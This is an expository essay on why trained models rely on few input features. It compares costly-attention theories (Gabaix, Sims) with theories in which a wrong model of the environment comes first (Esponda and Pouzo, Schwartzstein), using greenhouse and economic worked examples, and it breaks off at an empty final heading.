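# Which input features trained models rely on when their internal model of the environment is misspecified

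## Misspecified models, input features and reliance

A machine-learning model does not have to use all of its inputs. For example, a neural network might be trained to forecast the temperature in a greenhouse one hour ahead from the current inside temperature, the outside temperature, the strength of the sunlight and the position of the roof vents. After training, its forecast might depend only on the current inside temperature. The forecast would still be decent on most days, since the temperature in a greenhouse seldom changes much in an hour, but it would fail on a morning when the sun comes out and the vents are shut.

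The same pattern occurs in driving systems. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes "copycat" policies, where a policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A copycat policy is trained on recordings of an expert. Because the expert's next action usually resembles the last one, the policy learns to repeat the previous action. It has low error on the recordings but fails badly on a real robot or car.

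The greenhouse network may have a wrong model of greenhouses, in which sunlight and vents have no effect. Economists and statisticians have developed versions of this explanation in some detail, and it may well be right in particular cases. But it is easy to accept this explanation too soon, because a network that had too little data, or that happened to learn to use the indoor thermometer first, could behave in exactly the same way.

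### Features, reliance and shortcuts

An input feature is a property of the input that someone could vary on its own, such as one sensor reading, the colour of an object in a picture, or a word in a prompt. A single feature can involve many numbers in the input. For example, the position of an object in a photograph is one feature, but it affects thousands of pixels.

A system's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Reliance can differ from case to case. For example, a good greenhouse forecast depends heavily on the vents on a hot afternoon and hardly at all on a mild night, so a single figure for reliance on the vents is an average over some set of conditions.

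Reliance on a shortcut feature does harm only when conditions change, because the feature predicts the target in training but not where the system is later used. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched category. At least three rules would have solved the training task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data indicated that the experimenters intended shape.

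The same definition applies to robots that take spoken or written instructions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), the shortcut is an irrelevant visual cue that is correlated with the instructed task in training. The test pairs the instruction for task A with the cue for task B and measures how often the robot attempts task B.

Both cases already contain a warning about wrong models. The star-and-moon network could represent both a shape rule and a position rule, and both fitted the training pictures. The problem was therefore not that the network was unable to represent the right answer.

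### Where a model can be wrong

"The network has a wrong model of its environment" can mean three different things, and they call for different evidence.

Misspecification can refer to the family of functions the learner can represent. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution, and misspecified otherwise. He gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Even with plenty of data and the best possible linear fit, the slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from. The economist Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines a misspecified agent in the same way and gives the example of a monopolist who assumes that demand falls linearly with price when the true relationship is curved. A misspecified learner can still have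 a best-fitting model, the member of its family closest to the truth. The usual measure of closeness is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Restricting the family of functions a model can represent may also keep it from relying on a feature it would do better without. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, would have prevented it from using the position shortcut.

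The claim may instead concern an explicit simulator. Some agents plan by running forward a component that predicts the environment's next state from its current state and a proposed action. This component can be wrong even if its model family includes the true dynamics. For example, a greenhouse simulator trained only on data from one winter, when the vents stayed shut, can't learn what opening them does, however flexible it is.

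An agent may also have no simulator, only a policy. Its "model" is then whatever picture of the environment would make sense of the policy's choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals almost as often as the best possible agent, its policy alone determines an approximation of how the environment moves from state to state. The procedure gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice is evidence of which way is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices determine the probabilities approximately. The proof assumes a finite environment, fully visible to the agent, in which every state can lead to every other.

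Under this result, an agent that performs imperfectly may still have learned nothing about rare transitions, so its implied model can have gaps in the situations where a rarely used input would matter. Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent's goals concern only the next step, even a perfect policy contains no useful information about the transition probabilities, so failing to recover a model from such a policy is not evidence that the agent's model is wrong.

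This kind of explanation can also be circular. If the policy's behaviour is the only evidence for the implied model, then saying that the policy does not respond to sunlight because its implied model leaves sunlight out just describes the behaviour twice. The wrong model explains the behaviour only if there is other evidence for it, such as the agent's choices on other tasks or a separate component that researchers can inspect.

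Economists define the environment and the agent's model of it separately. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) splits every game into an objective game, which is how things are, and a subjective model, which is how the players perceive them. Researchers often know neither exactly for a trained network, which is one reason so many of the clean experiments use artificial data.

### Predicting, containing, using, causing

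Even people who are clear on what "wrong model" means can easily misread the evidence about a single feature, because they tend to confuse four separate facts about that feature.

A feature's predictivity is how well it alone predicts the target in the training data. In the two-category tasks in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), a predictivity of 0.9 means that a guess from that feature alone is right 90% of the time. Predictivity is a property of the data, so a network does not necessarily use a predictive feature. In the stars and moons example, shape predicted the category in training, but the network did not use it.

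A network can also carry a feature in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without relying on it. A probe, which is a small model trained to read activations, can recover the feature even if the network doesn't use it. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2018), a survey of how people overlook relevant information, gives the example of an economist who knows the current interest rate but may not take it into account when she buys a sweater. Similarly, the greenhouse network might carry the sunlight reading through several layers and then give it no weight in the forecast.

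A feature's causal role is different again, because it concerns the environment. In Steinhardt's example, margarine consumption might track the divorce rate, and so predict it, without causing any divorces. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan. The token helped predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others, but it plays no causal role. A feature can also have a causal effect without being predictive. Vents that stay shut throughout the training period strongly affect temperature, but their reading cannot predict anything because it never varies.

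Input sparsity means reliance on few input features. It does not follow from having few active neurons or few non-zero weights. For example, a network with one hidden neuron and five weights can average four sensor readings and so depend on all of them. Conversely, a network with millions of non-zero weights can depend on only one reading if the contributions of the others cancel out along different paths. Pruning nine tenths of a network's weights therefore makes it smaller but does not necessarily change which inputs it uses.

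### The reliance ratio

How little is too little? A weak response may be the right one, so reliance needs a standard to compare it with. The reliance ratio is the system's response to a feature divided by the response that would be optimal. Gabaix calls it the attention parameter and writes it as *m*:

$$m = \frac{\text{actual change in output per unit of the feature}}{\text{optimal change in output per unit of the feature}}$$

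Suppose the best possible greenhouse forecast rises by 0.8 degrees for each extra degree on the outdoor thermometer, with the other readings fixed, and a network's forecast rises by 0.2. The ratio of the network's response to the best response is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the outdoor reading drops 4 degrees below its usual value, the best forecast falls by 3.2 degrees and the network's falls by 0.8, which is how far the best forecast would fall if the reading dropped by 1 degree. A ratio of 0 means no response, 1 means the optimal response, and anything above 1 is an overreaction.

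Everything turns on the denominator, and noise is the first complication. Gabaix works through the case of a person who sees a true value blurred by random error. The best response to the blurred signal is weaker than the best response to the truth, by a factor

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where the variance of the true value is on top and the variance of the error joins it below. Go back to the greenhouse and say that the 0.8 was the effect of the true outdoor temperature, that the thermometer is so poor that its errors vary as much as the weather does, and that no other reading gives the outdoor temperature away. Then λ is one half, the optimal response to the reading is 0.4, and the network that looked badly inattentive at 0.25 has a ratio of 0.5. Its response had seemed to fall short by 0.6, and 0.4 of that was sensible caution about a bad instrument.

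The optimum is hard to find in practice. For people, Gabaix describes two methods: watch the same people in a setting where the information is impossible to miss, or watch experts. Neither transfers easily to a network trained on photographs. Experimenters who generate the data themselves can calculate the optimum, as Hermann and colleagues did. They then subtracted an optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, rather than taking a ratio. The difference still works when the optimal response is zero, as with a cue that has nothing to do with the task, whereas the ratio would require dividing by zero. Hermann and colleagues also note that when features are correlated, some use of the less predictive one is optimal, so reliance on a shortcut is a mistake only when it exceeds that amount.

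### Explanations that compete

A ratio of 0.25 records what a network does. At least five different causes could produce it.

Agents may ignore some variables because attention takes effort or processing capacity. ("Attention" here means taking a variable into account, as in economics, not the attention layers of transformer networks.) *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) starts from the observation that an agent's sensors and memory usually supply more information than it can process, so it has to keep some and drop the rest. *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2011) builds a theory of choice on a similar trade-off, in which people leave out the variables that matter least. If this explanation is right, raising the stakes should increase reliance, and in the human studies that Gabaix surveys, attention is higher when incentives are stronger. It is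 less obvious what would limit attention in a neural network. Ordinary training does not penalize reading a sensor, so the explanation requires something that does, such as a penalty on large weights, or a narrow layer that cannot pass everything on.

A system may ignore the feature because its model of the environment wrongly treats it as irrelevant. In a model that Gabaix credits to the economist Joshua Schwartzstein, a person who doubts that a piece of information is useful does not look at it, and so never sees the evidence that would remove the doubt. This explanation is the closest to the everyday idea of a wrong model, but it fits a standard network awkwardly, because every training example includes every reading, whether or not the network has used it so far. It fits better where a system's own actions determine what data it gets.

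A model may ignore a relevant feature because its model family cannot express the feature's effect. Suppose that a quantity depends on the product of two independent readings, each of which averages zero. The best weighted sum of the readings then gives both a weight of zero. A richer model family can fix this, but more data cannot. Misspecification can also increase reliance on a feature. Steinhardt imagines a model of drink purchases that has no information about the weather. Another variable that correlates with hot days may then pick up the weather's effect, so the model relies on that variable more than it should.

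There may be too little data. With forty days of records, a modest effect of the outdoor temperature is hard to tell from noise, and a cautious training method will shrink the estimate towards zero. Steinhardt stresses that this is a separate problem from misspecification, which persists however much data there is. Adding data is therefore a fairly clean test of which problem is present, as long as the new data covers the same conditions as before. If it includes new conditions, such as a summer with the vents open, an improvement could have come from the variety rather than the quantity.

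Even when the model family contains the right answer and the data favour it, a network may come to rely on another feature because training finds that one first. Gradient training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error. A feature that is easy to extract (researchers call this availability) can remove most of the error early and leave little for a slower feature to correct. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely more on a more available feature than on a more predictive one.

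These causes can combine, and the effort of processing information is especially hard to separate from a wrong model. Gabaix's inattentive consumer ends up with a simplified model of the world because thinking about everything would take too much effort. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), a framework for describing decision-makers from their behaviour, likewise assumes that it takes effort for an agent to move its internal model away from the one it started with. In both, the effort required produces the wrong model, which appears alongside a short list of used inputs. Under the misspecification hypothesis, the wrong model instead causes the agent to neglect inputs. Finding both in a trained network therefore doesn't show which came first. Testing that requires changing one and seeing whether the other changes too.

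## Models in which attention is costly

In Gabaix's theory, the cost of attention comes first and the wrong model follows from it. His 2011 draft starts with a person who has to choose one number, such as how much to spend this month. The best choice is a weighted sum of many variables:

$$a^* = \mu_1 x_1 + \mu_2 x_2 + \dots + \mu_n x_n$$

The variables include the person's wealth and the interest rate, but also demographic trends in China and recent discoveries in the supply of copper. The true weight μ of a variable is the amount by which the choice should change when that variable rises by one unit. Most true weights are small, and a person who does not want to think about ten thousand variables can use other weights, *m*, most of which are zero. (In this draft *m* stands for the weight itself, so the reliance ratio is *m*/μ.)

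Suppose for simplicity that the variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then using *m* instead of μ loses ½Σ(*m* − μ)² on average. Gabaix adds a cost for the weights, and the person minimises the total:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (m_i-\mu_i)^2 + \kappa \sum_i |m_i|^{\alpha}$$

Here κ sets how costly attention is, and α sets the shape of that cost, which determines whether the person ignores any variables completely.

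### Three shapes of cost

With α = 2, the cost grows with the square of the weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives *m* = μ/(1 + 2κ), so the person shrinks every weight by the same proportion and drops none, because a very small weight adds almost no cost but still removes some error.

With α = 0, the person incurs a fixed penalty κ for each variable used, however large its weight. Dropping a variable loses ½μ², so the person keeps it, at full weight, when |μ| is at least √(2κ), and otherwise drops it. In the simple problem above, the person can decide about each variable separately, but in general the value of one variable depends on which others the person uses. The person may then have to compare whole subsets, and a thousand variables have more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets. Gabaix notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

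With α = 1, the cost is proportional to the size of the weight. For a positive μ, the derivative of the total is *m* − μ + κ, which is zero at *m* = μ − κ. That solution is only available if μ is larger than κ. Otherwise even the first bit of weight costs more than it saves, and the best weight is zero. Negative weights work the same way in reverse, which gives the rule known as soft thresholding:

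$$m = \operatorname{sign}(\mu)\cdot\max(|\mu|-\kappa,\,0)$$

The table applies all three costs to four variables, with κ = 0.2.

| True weight μ | Squared cost (α = 2) | Fixed fee (α = 0) | Proportional cost (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The squared cost divides everything by 1.4, so the reliance ratio is 0.71 for all four variables. The fixed fee has a cut-off at √0.4, or about 0.63, and only the first variable survives. The proportional cost takes 0.2 off each weight, which leaves ratios of 0.78, 0.5, 0 and 0. (A κ of 0.2 is not the same burden under the three costs, so the pattern down each column means more than a comparison across a row.)

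Gabaix prefers α = 1 because it is the only value that both drops variables and keeps the problem convex. In a convex problem, small steps downhill lead to the best answer. Statisticians call the α = 1 penalty the lasso and can also derive it as protection against errors in the inputs.

### The sparse max

The 2014 version of Gabaix's paper extends this idea to almost any choice. He replaces the usual maximization with what he calls the "sparse max". The agent first chooses how much attention to give each variable, from 0 to 1. The agent then pretends that each variable has moved from its usual value by only that fraction of its true movement, and picks the best action for this simplified world.

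The attention chosen in the first step is the reliance ratio; call it *r*. For the weighted-sum problem, with a cost proportional to attention, it is

$$r_i = \max\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{\sigma_i^2\mu_i^2},\,0\right)$$

where σ is the typical size of the variable's movements. The agent ignores any variable whose typical movement would change the choice by less than √κ. With κ = 0.04, the cut-off for the four variables in the table is again 0.2, and the ratios are 0.95, 0.75, 0 and 0. For other kinds of choice, attention also rises with the loss from choosing badly.

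A variable can have a large effect and still fall below the cut-off because it rarely changes. A greenhouse forecaster of this kind would ignore vents that open twice a year, and would be badly wrong on those two days. The formula also never gives a ratio above 1, so it cannot produce the over-reliance in Steinhardt's drinks example, where one variable's weight includes the effect of another that the model leaves out.

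Gabaix's main application is shopping. A consumer who ignores a price uses a default instead, typically the long-run average. Suppose a consumer has 3 to spend on two goods and would normally spend half on each. The true prices are 1 and 2, but the consumer thinks both are 1. A fully attentive consumer would buy 1.5 units of the first good and 0.75 of the second. The inattentive consumer wants equal amounts and ends up with one unit of each, which is all the budget covers at the true prices.

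In standard demand theory, after compensation for the change in purchasing power, a rise in the price of tea affects coffee purchases exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects tea purchases. Gabaix shows that inattention breaks this symmetry, because it multiplies each response by the attention paid to the price that changed. If a rise in the tea price changes coffee purchases by 0.3 and an equal rise in the coffee price changes tea purchases by 0.6, shoppers pay half as much attention to the price of tea as to the price of coffee. An economist can therefore infer relative, but not absolute, attention from choices alone, without knowing the optimal response to either price.

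### When the cost is on information

The economist Christopher Sims proposed a different cost in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). The more information an agent's action reveals about the state of the world, the higher the cost, with information measured as in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. This leads to different behaviour from Gabaix's cost, though the two ideas seem similar.

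Suppose the same four variables are normally distributed. The agent needs only their weighted sum, *a*\*, and it uses the least attention by learning that sum approximately. If it can take in one bit of information, the standard formula from information theory gives an average action of 0.75 × *a*\*, plus random noise. Every variable then has a reliance ratio of 0.75, including the one whose true weight is −0.05. As Gabaix puts it, the decision is "noisy but not sparse". A limit on capacity alone therefore does not imply that an agent ignores any variable.

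The agent drops variables only if the limit on information applies to each variable separately, before they are combined. Suppose the agent must learn about the four variables one at a time before combining them, with a penalty of κ per unit of information (measured with natural logarithms). The best average response is then a ratio of max(1 − κ/μ², 0), which is again the sparse max formula, with σ equal to 1.

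This also means that sparsity depends on how the inputs are represented. Gabaix gives the example of a person predicting growth in real wages, which is nominal wage growth minus inflation. If the person receives those two numbers separately and attends less to inflation, higher inflation makes real wages seem to grow faster than they do. If the person receives real wage growth directly, the mistake disappears. Sims's agent would dampen the prediction equally in both cases. A claim that a system uses "few inputs" is therefore incomplete without a definition of what counts as an input.

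Discrete choices are an exception to Sims's noisy but even attention. If the agent must pick from a list of actions, a pure information cost can lead it to ignore some of them completely. Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, give the general solution, which in simplified notation is

$$p(a\mid x) \propto p(a)\,e^{U(x,a)/c}$$

where *U* is the payoff from action *a* in situation *x*, *c* is the price of information, and *p*(*a*) is how often the agent takes the action overall. An action with an overall frequency of zero stays at zero in every situation, however good it would be in some of them.

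For example, suppose sunshine and cloud are equally likely, and a greenhouse controller can leave the vents shut, for a payoff of 0.75 in any weather, or open them, for a payoff of 1 in sunshine and 0 under cloud. A controller that knew the weather would open the vents half the time. When attention is costly, the controller should never open them if the average of *e*^(*U*/*c*) is no greater for opening them than for leaving them shut. When *c* is 0.5, the averages are 4.2 for opening and 4.5 for leaving them shut, so the vents stay shut and the sunlight reading has no effect. When *c* is 0.25, the averages are 27.8 and 20.1, and the sunlight reading becomes worth checking.

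If both actions had the same average payoff, the controller would use some information about the weather, however large the penalty for using it. An agent ignores an option when that option's average payoff is much lower than the alternative's and the penalty for using information is high. It then has no reason to read the inputs that would have shown when to take that option.

### The cost produces the wrong model

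The agent in Gabaix's 2011 draft knows each variable and its current value but discards the small ones. It ignores copper discoveries when deciding how much to spend, for example, even though it does not believe they are irrelevant. Gabaix compares this to an economist who leaves things out of a model despite knowing how to include them. The agent then acts on a misspecified model, but the misspecification results from the cost of attention.

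Higher stakes should therefore lead a person who ignores a variable to save attention to start using it again, even without new data about its effect. A person who mistakenly believes the variable is irrelevant has no such reason to use it.

Gabaix argues that the agent doesn't have to solve the full problem to know which variables to ignore. If it did, there would be no point in simplifying the problem. In his account, the agent needs only a rough sense of each variable's importance near the usual state of affairs, and uses a quadratic approximation to the losses. He suggests that fast, unconscious thinking could supply that rough sense.

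The answer is reasonable for everyday choices, but it can leave the agent ignorant of when an input matters. Suppose that opening the vents has no effect on the best action when the outside temperature is at its usual value, but a large effect on cold nights. An agent that judges importance at the usual values would ignore the vents even on those nights. It would do so because of a poor approximation as well as the cost of attention. The theory's separation between the two is exact only when the payoff is quadratic and the best action is a weighted sum.

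A person may also have all the facts, know that they matter, and still fail to put them together. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) presents a theory based on a limit to how many facts someone can combine at once. In its example, Mr. Green has to decide whether to sell an asset this year or next. Five facts about his income and two tax rules together imply that he will pay $160,000 in total if he sells now and $155,000 if he waits. He may notice that the ordinary tax rate on the gain is the same in both years, conclude that timing makes no difference, and sell now. He has left out a relevant fact without ever weighing its importance against the effort of using it.

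### Evidence from people

Gabaix's survey collects estimates of how attentive people are, and the average is 0.44. Most of the studies behind this average look at goods with a visible price and a less visible extra charge, such as a tax or shipping. Researchers estimate the reliance ratio for the extra charge, so a buyer who reacts to a $1 tax as if it were 44 cents has a ratio of 0.44. Other methods in the survey include tracking people's eye or mouse movements, asking them directly, and checking whether a reminder changes what they do.

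In one of the best-known cases, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft (2009) estimated a ratio of 0.35 for sales tax that shops add at the till. Most of the shoppers they surveyed knew which goods were taxed. This supports the costly-attention account, since the shoppers had the knowledge and did not use it.

Economists tend to study inattention where they expect to find it, so the average of 0.44 probably overstates how inattentive people are in general. Estimates can also differ within the same context. Gabaix cites one study that found car buyers give fuel costs a weight of 0.72 and another that could not rule out full attention.

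An average can also hide large differences between individuals. In the table above, the proportional cost gave a variable with a true weight of 0.4 a used weight of 0.2. A crowd in which half the people use the full weight and half ignore the variable has the same average. Gabaix shows more generally that soft thresholding can describe the average of many people who each make an all-or-nothing choice but face different fees. The same problem would arise for a figure averaged over many trained networks, or over many inputs to one network.

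Planning experiments give more direct evidence that people simplify on purpose. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022), participants steered through on-screen mazes past several block-shaped obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each one. The researchers tested a model in which a person plans in a simplified maze that contains only some of the obstacles. The model scores each simplified maze by how well the resulting plan works in the real one, minus a penalty for every obstacle included.

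Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. Memory tests and records of mouse movements supported the same prediction. The basic version of the task showed the full maze on the screen, so participants did not neglect obstacles for lack of information. However, the model scores each simplified maze against the real one, so it faces the same objection as Gabaix's theory. It describes which simplification is worth having but does not explain how a person finds it without considering everything first.

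### What could act as a cost in a network

The most obvious candidate for a counterpart to κ in a network is the penalty on large weights that engineers add to training to prevent overfitting. The match is exact in a linear model with independent, standardised inputs and plenty of data, where a squared penalty gives the α = 2 column of the table and an absolute-value penalty gives the α = 1 column.

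With more layers, the result depends on how the inputs are connected. In a linear network where each input has its own path of two weights, the input's effect on the output is the product of those weights, *m*. The usual squared penalty is (κ/2) times the sum of the squares of all the weights. For a given *m*, this penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, where it equals κ|*m*|. The squared penalty on the weights therefore acts as a penalty proportional to the size of the input's effect. For the four variables above, the best values of *m* are 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.

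If the same inputs pass through a shared hidden layer, as in ordinary networks, the smallest penalty for a given set of effects is κ√(Σ*m*²), which depends on all of them together. The best solution multiplies every true weight by about 0.80, giving 0.72, 0.32, 0.08 and −0.04, and no input drops out. As with Sims's agent, a cost that applies only after the inputs have been mixed makes the system respond less to all of them. These calculations are for linear networks at the exact minimum of the penalised loss, so they are only a guide to practical networks. They suggest that the presence of a weight penalty in the training code is not enough to explain why a network ignores a sensor.

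An absolute-value penalty on the first layer alone applies to weights that belong to particular inputs, but it needs some limit on the later weights to have much effect. Without one, many networks could avoid most of the penalty by making the first-layer weights smaller and the later ones larger, which leaves the output unchanged.

Training can also include an information cost. Leibfried and Braun derived training rules that penalise the information an output carries about its input, either for the whole network or for each neuron. In effect, the rules penalise outputs that differ from the average output. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to give the same output for every input. On images of handwritten digits, they found that the penalty prevented overfitting and gave results competitive with other methods. This result concerns accuracy and does not show that the networks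 used fewer pixels. A penalty on the whole network's output is like Sims's cost, so there is no general reason to expect that they would.

A narrow layer limits attention less than it seems to, since even a single hidden neuron can pass on a weighted sum of every input. When there are several outputs, a narrow layer has to discard some information, but it may lose only a combination of inputs while every individual input still affects the result. Capacity may matter more for features that are useful only together. A small network might use sunlight and vent position separately but fail to compute how they interact, which resembles the problem Akerlof and colleagues describe.

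### Fitting the theory to image classifiers

In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) tested whether trained networks behave like agents with an information cost. They fitted a model of such an agent to 200 convolutional networks from five families. The networks sorted small colour images into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each family and training schedule, the researchers compared 20 networks that had trained for different lengths of time.

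In the model, each network is an agent that receives some information about an image's true class and then chooses a label. Each agent has its own payoffs for right and wrong labels, and all of them face the same information cost. Under the test, the networks' behaviour is consistent with rational inattention if and only if some set of payoffs and costs satisfies two conditions. First, no agent could do better by switching to a different label, given what its choice reveals about the true class. Second, no agent would prefer another network's pattern of accuracy after accounting for the difference in cost.

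Every group of networks passed by a wide margin. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on images with various amounts of added noise, and also used the fitted model to predict accuracy at noise levels in between. The average error for any class and network family was at most 5.9 percentage points. The model succeeds as a compact description, but they contrast it with interpolating between hundreds of thousands of network weights. Averaging the accuracies at the two neighbouring noise levels would be a more demanding comparison.

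We can learn very little from the fit about which features the networks use. In this model, the "state" that the agent uses attention to learn is the correct class, and the test uses only the probabilities that a network gives each label for images of each class. If one classifier recognised ships by their hulls and another by the water around them, but both gave the same probabilities, they would get the same test result.

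Passing the test also does not show that a cost shaped the networks. Researchers construct the cost from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it separately. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy point out that a single network always passes, because some cost will fit any one pattern of choices. Setting every payoff to zero also satisfies the test, so Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy report the margins by which networks pass.

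The fitted payoffs are not unique either, and they can be hard to take literally. In the simplest payoffs that fitted VGG16 networks trained on one schedule, the payoff for correctly labelling a truck was about 100 times that for a ship. For a second schedule that differed only in how quickly the learning rate fell, the payoff for a ship was about 12 times that for a truck. It seems unlikely that this difference in training changed the relative importance of the two labels so much.

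As *Inverse Decision Modeling* discusses, an agent's behaviour reveals nothing useful about its goals or limitations without assumptions about how the agent plans. If an image classifier confuses cats with dogs, the attention cost of telling them apart may be high, or the classifier may have been trained on too few pictures of cats. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy suggest replacing the class label with designed image features, which would at least make the model more relevant to the question of what the network relies on.

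## Models in which a mistaken belief decides what is noticed

A person may also ignore a variable because they wrongly believe that it has no effect. Economists have found several ways in which such a belief can survive experience, even when evidence is free and keeps arriving. In their theories, unlike Gabaix's, the wrong model comes before the inattention.

### How an agent settles on a wrong model

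In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo study an agent whose family of possible models does not contain the truth. The agent takes an action, sees the result, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and repeats. Its beliefs end up on the model θ that minimises

$$K(\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(\text{true}_x \,\|\, \theta_x\big)$$

where σ(*x*) is how often the agent takes action *x*, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of results and the one that θ predicts.

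Bayes' rule shifts belief toward whichever of two models is closer to the truth, even if both are wrong, because each new result multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of that ratio is, on average, the difference between the two models' divergences from the truth. If one model is closer by 0.1 per observation, even odds become about *e*¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1, after 100 observations.

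In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent takes the actions that are best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of its actions as well as its family of models allows. Actions it never takes have zero weight in measuring that fit, so the agent can believe anything about them that the family allows.

Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist with no costs who can charge either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price. The monopolist believes sales are *a* − *b* × price, plus random noise, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which the monopolist has ruled out.

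If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. This line correctly predicts sales at 2, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. The monopolist therefore tries charging 10 and sells only 2 units. If it kept charging 10, its best-fitting lines would correctly predict sales at 10 but would also predict a revenue of at least 53 from charging 2, so it would return to 2.

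The only equilibrium is a mixture, in which the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that *a* = 40 and *b* = 10/3.

| Price | True average sales | True revenue | Believed sales | Believed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 6.7 | 66.7 |

The monopolist thinks the two prices are equally good, though one earns more than three times as much as the other. Its average revenue from the mixture is 66.7, exactly what it expects, so it would find nothing wrong if it checked only that average.

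The monopolist misjudges the size of an effect, but in another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples a wrong model leads an instructor to see an effect that doesn't exist. The instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, but she believes that the second equals the first plus the effect of her feedback. Suppose she praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest. The performances she criticises average −0.8 and the ones that follow average 0, so criticism seems to raise performance by 0.8. Praise likewise seems to lower it by 0.8, so she starts to criticise some good performances as well.

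A wrong model can also be harmless. Suppose tax rates rise with income, but a worker thinks one rate applies to everything they earn. The worker learns the average rate, which is lower than the rate on an extra hour's pay, and works too much. Another worker, also wrongly, believes tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. In Esponda and Pouzo's model, this worker learns the correct average rate on extra income near their current earnings and works the right amount. So even independent proof that a system's model is wrong would not show that its reliance on any particular input is wrong.

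### Recording only what seems to matter

The agents in these examples at least see all the results of their actions. In Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, the agent also decides what to remember. It predicts an outcome from two variables, *x* and *z*. It always notices *x*, which might be something obvious such as a person's occupation, but it records *z* only if

$$\pi_z > b$$

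where π is the probability that the agent currently gives to *z* being useful for prediction, and *b* is how busy the agent is. The information is free and in plain view.

Schwartzstein's main example is a student who learns to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly during recreation and nobody is friendly at work, whatever their job. The student's conversations divide as follows:

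| | At work | During recreation |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 25% | 10% |
| Other people | 25% | 40% |

A student who ignores the situation sees that professors are friendly 10 times out of 35 (29%) and other people 40 times out of 65 (62%). The student concludes that being a professor makes people less friendly. The reliance ratio for the situation is 0, and the student responds to occupation when it would be best to ignore it.

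Schwartzstein gives a formula for the response to *x* when it has two values and the agent never records *z*:

$$\text{response to } x = R + \frac{\phi}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

Here *R* is the average true effect of *x*, which is zero for occupation. The term φ measures how strongly *x* is associated with situations that favour the outcome. Professors are scarce in the situation where people are friendly, so φ is −0.075. Dividing this by the variance, 0.2275, gives a response of −0.33, the difference between 29% and 62%. If professors and other people had the same mix of work and recreation, φ would be zero and the student would not judge professors to be less friendly, but would still ignore the situation.

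More conversations do not help if the student starts with π below *b*, because the student never remembers the situation in which a conversation took place. Schwartzstein assumes that the student naively treats "not recorded" as if it were one more kind of situation. Since this value never varies, it provides no evidence about whether situations matter, and π stays where it started. A more sophisticated student might wonder why the same people are friendly on some days and not on others, and suspect that something is missing from memory.

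The theory does limit which errors can last. The student cannot keep believing that professors are almost never friendly, because the remembered conversations contradict that belief. A lasting forecast has to match the true averages for the variables the student records.

Schwartzstein interprets *b* as depending partly on motivation. Higher stakes could therefore lead the agent to start recording a variable *z* it had thought was probably irrelevant, so a response to incentives is weaker evidence for the costly-attention account than it first appears. A better test might be to require people to attend to *z* for a while and then lift the requirement. An agent in Schwartzstein's model that has learned that *z* matters keeps recording it, whereas an agent that had always known this but found recording *z* too much trouble would go back to ignoring it.

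Random variation in *b* can also force the agent to attend to *z*. Schwartzstein proves that if the agent always has some chance of recording *z*, the error eventually disappears. The agent takes longer to discover the cause of its error when the outcomes are easier to explain without *z*, which can be the case even when it overreacts strongly to *x*.

### Errors that survive unlimited data

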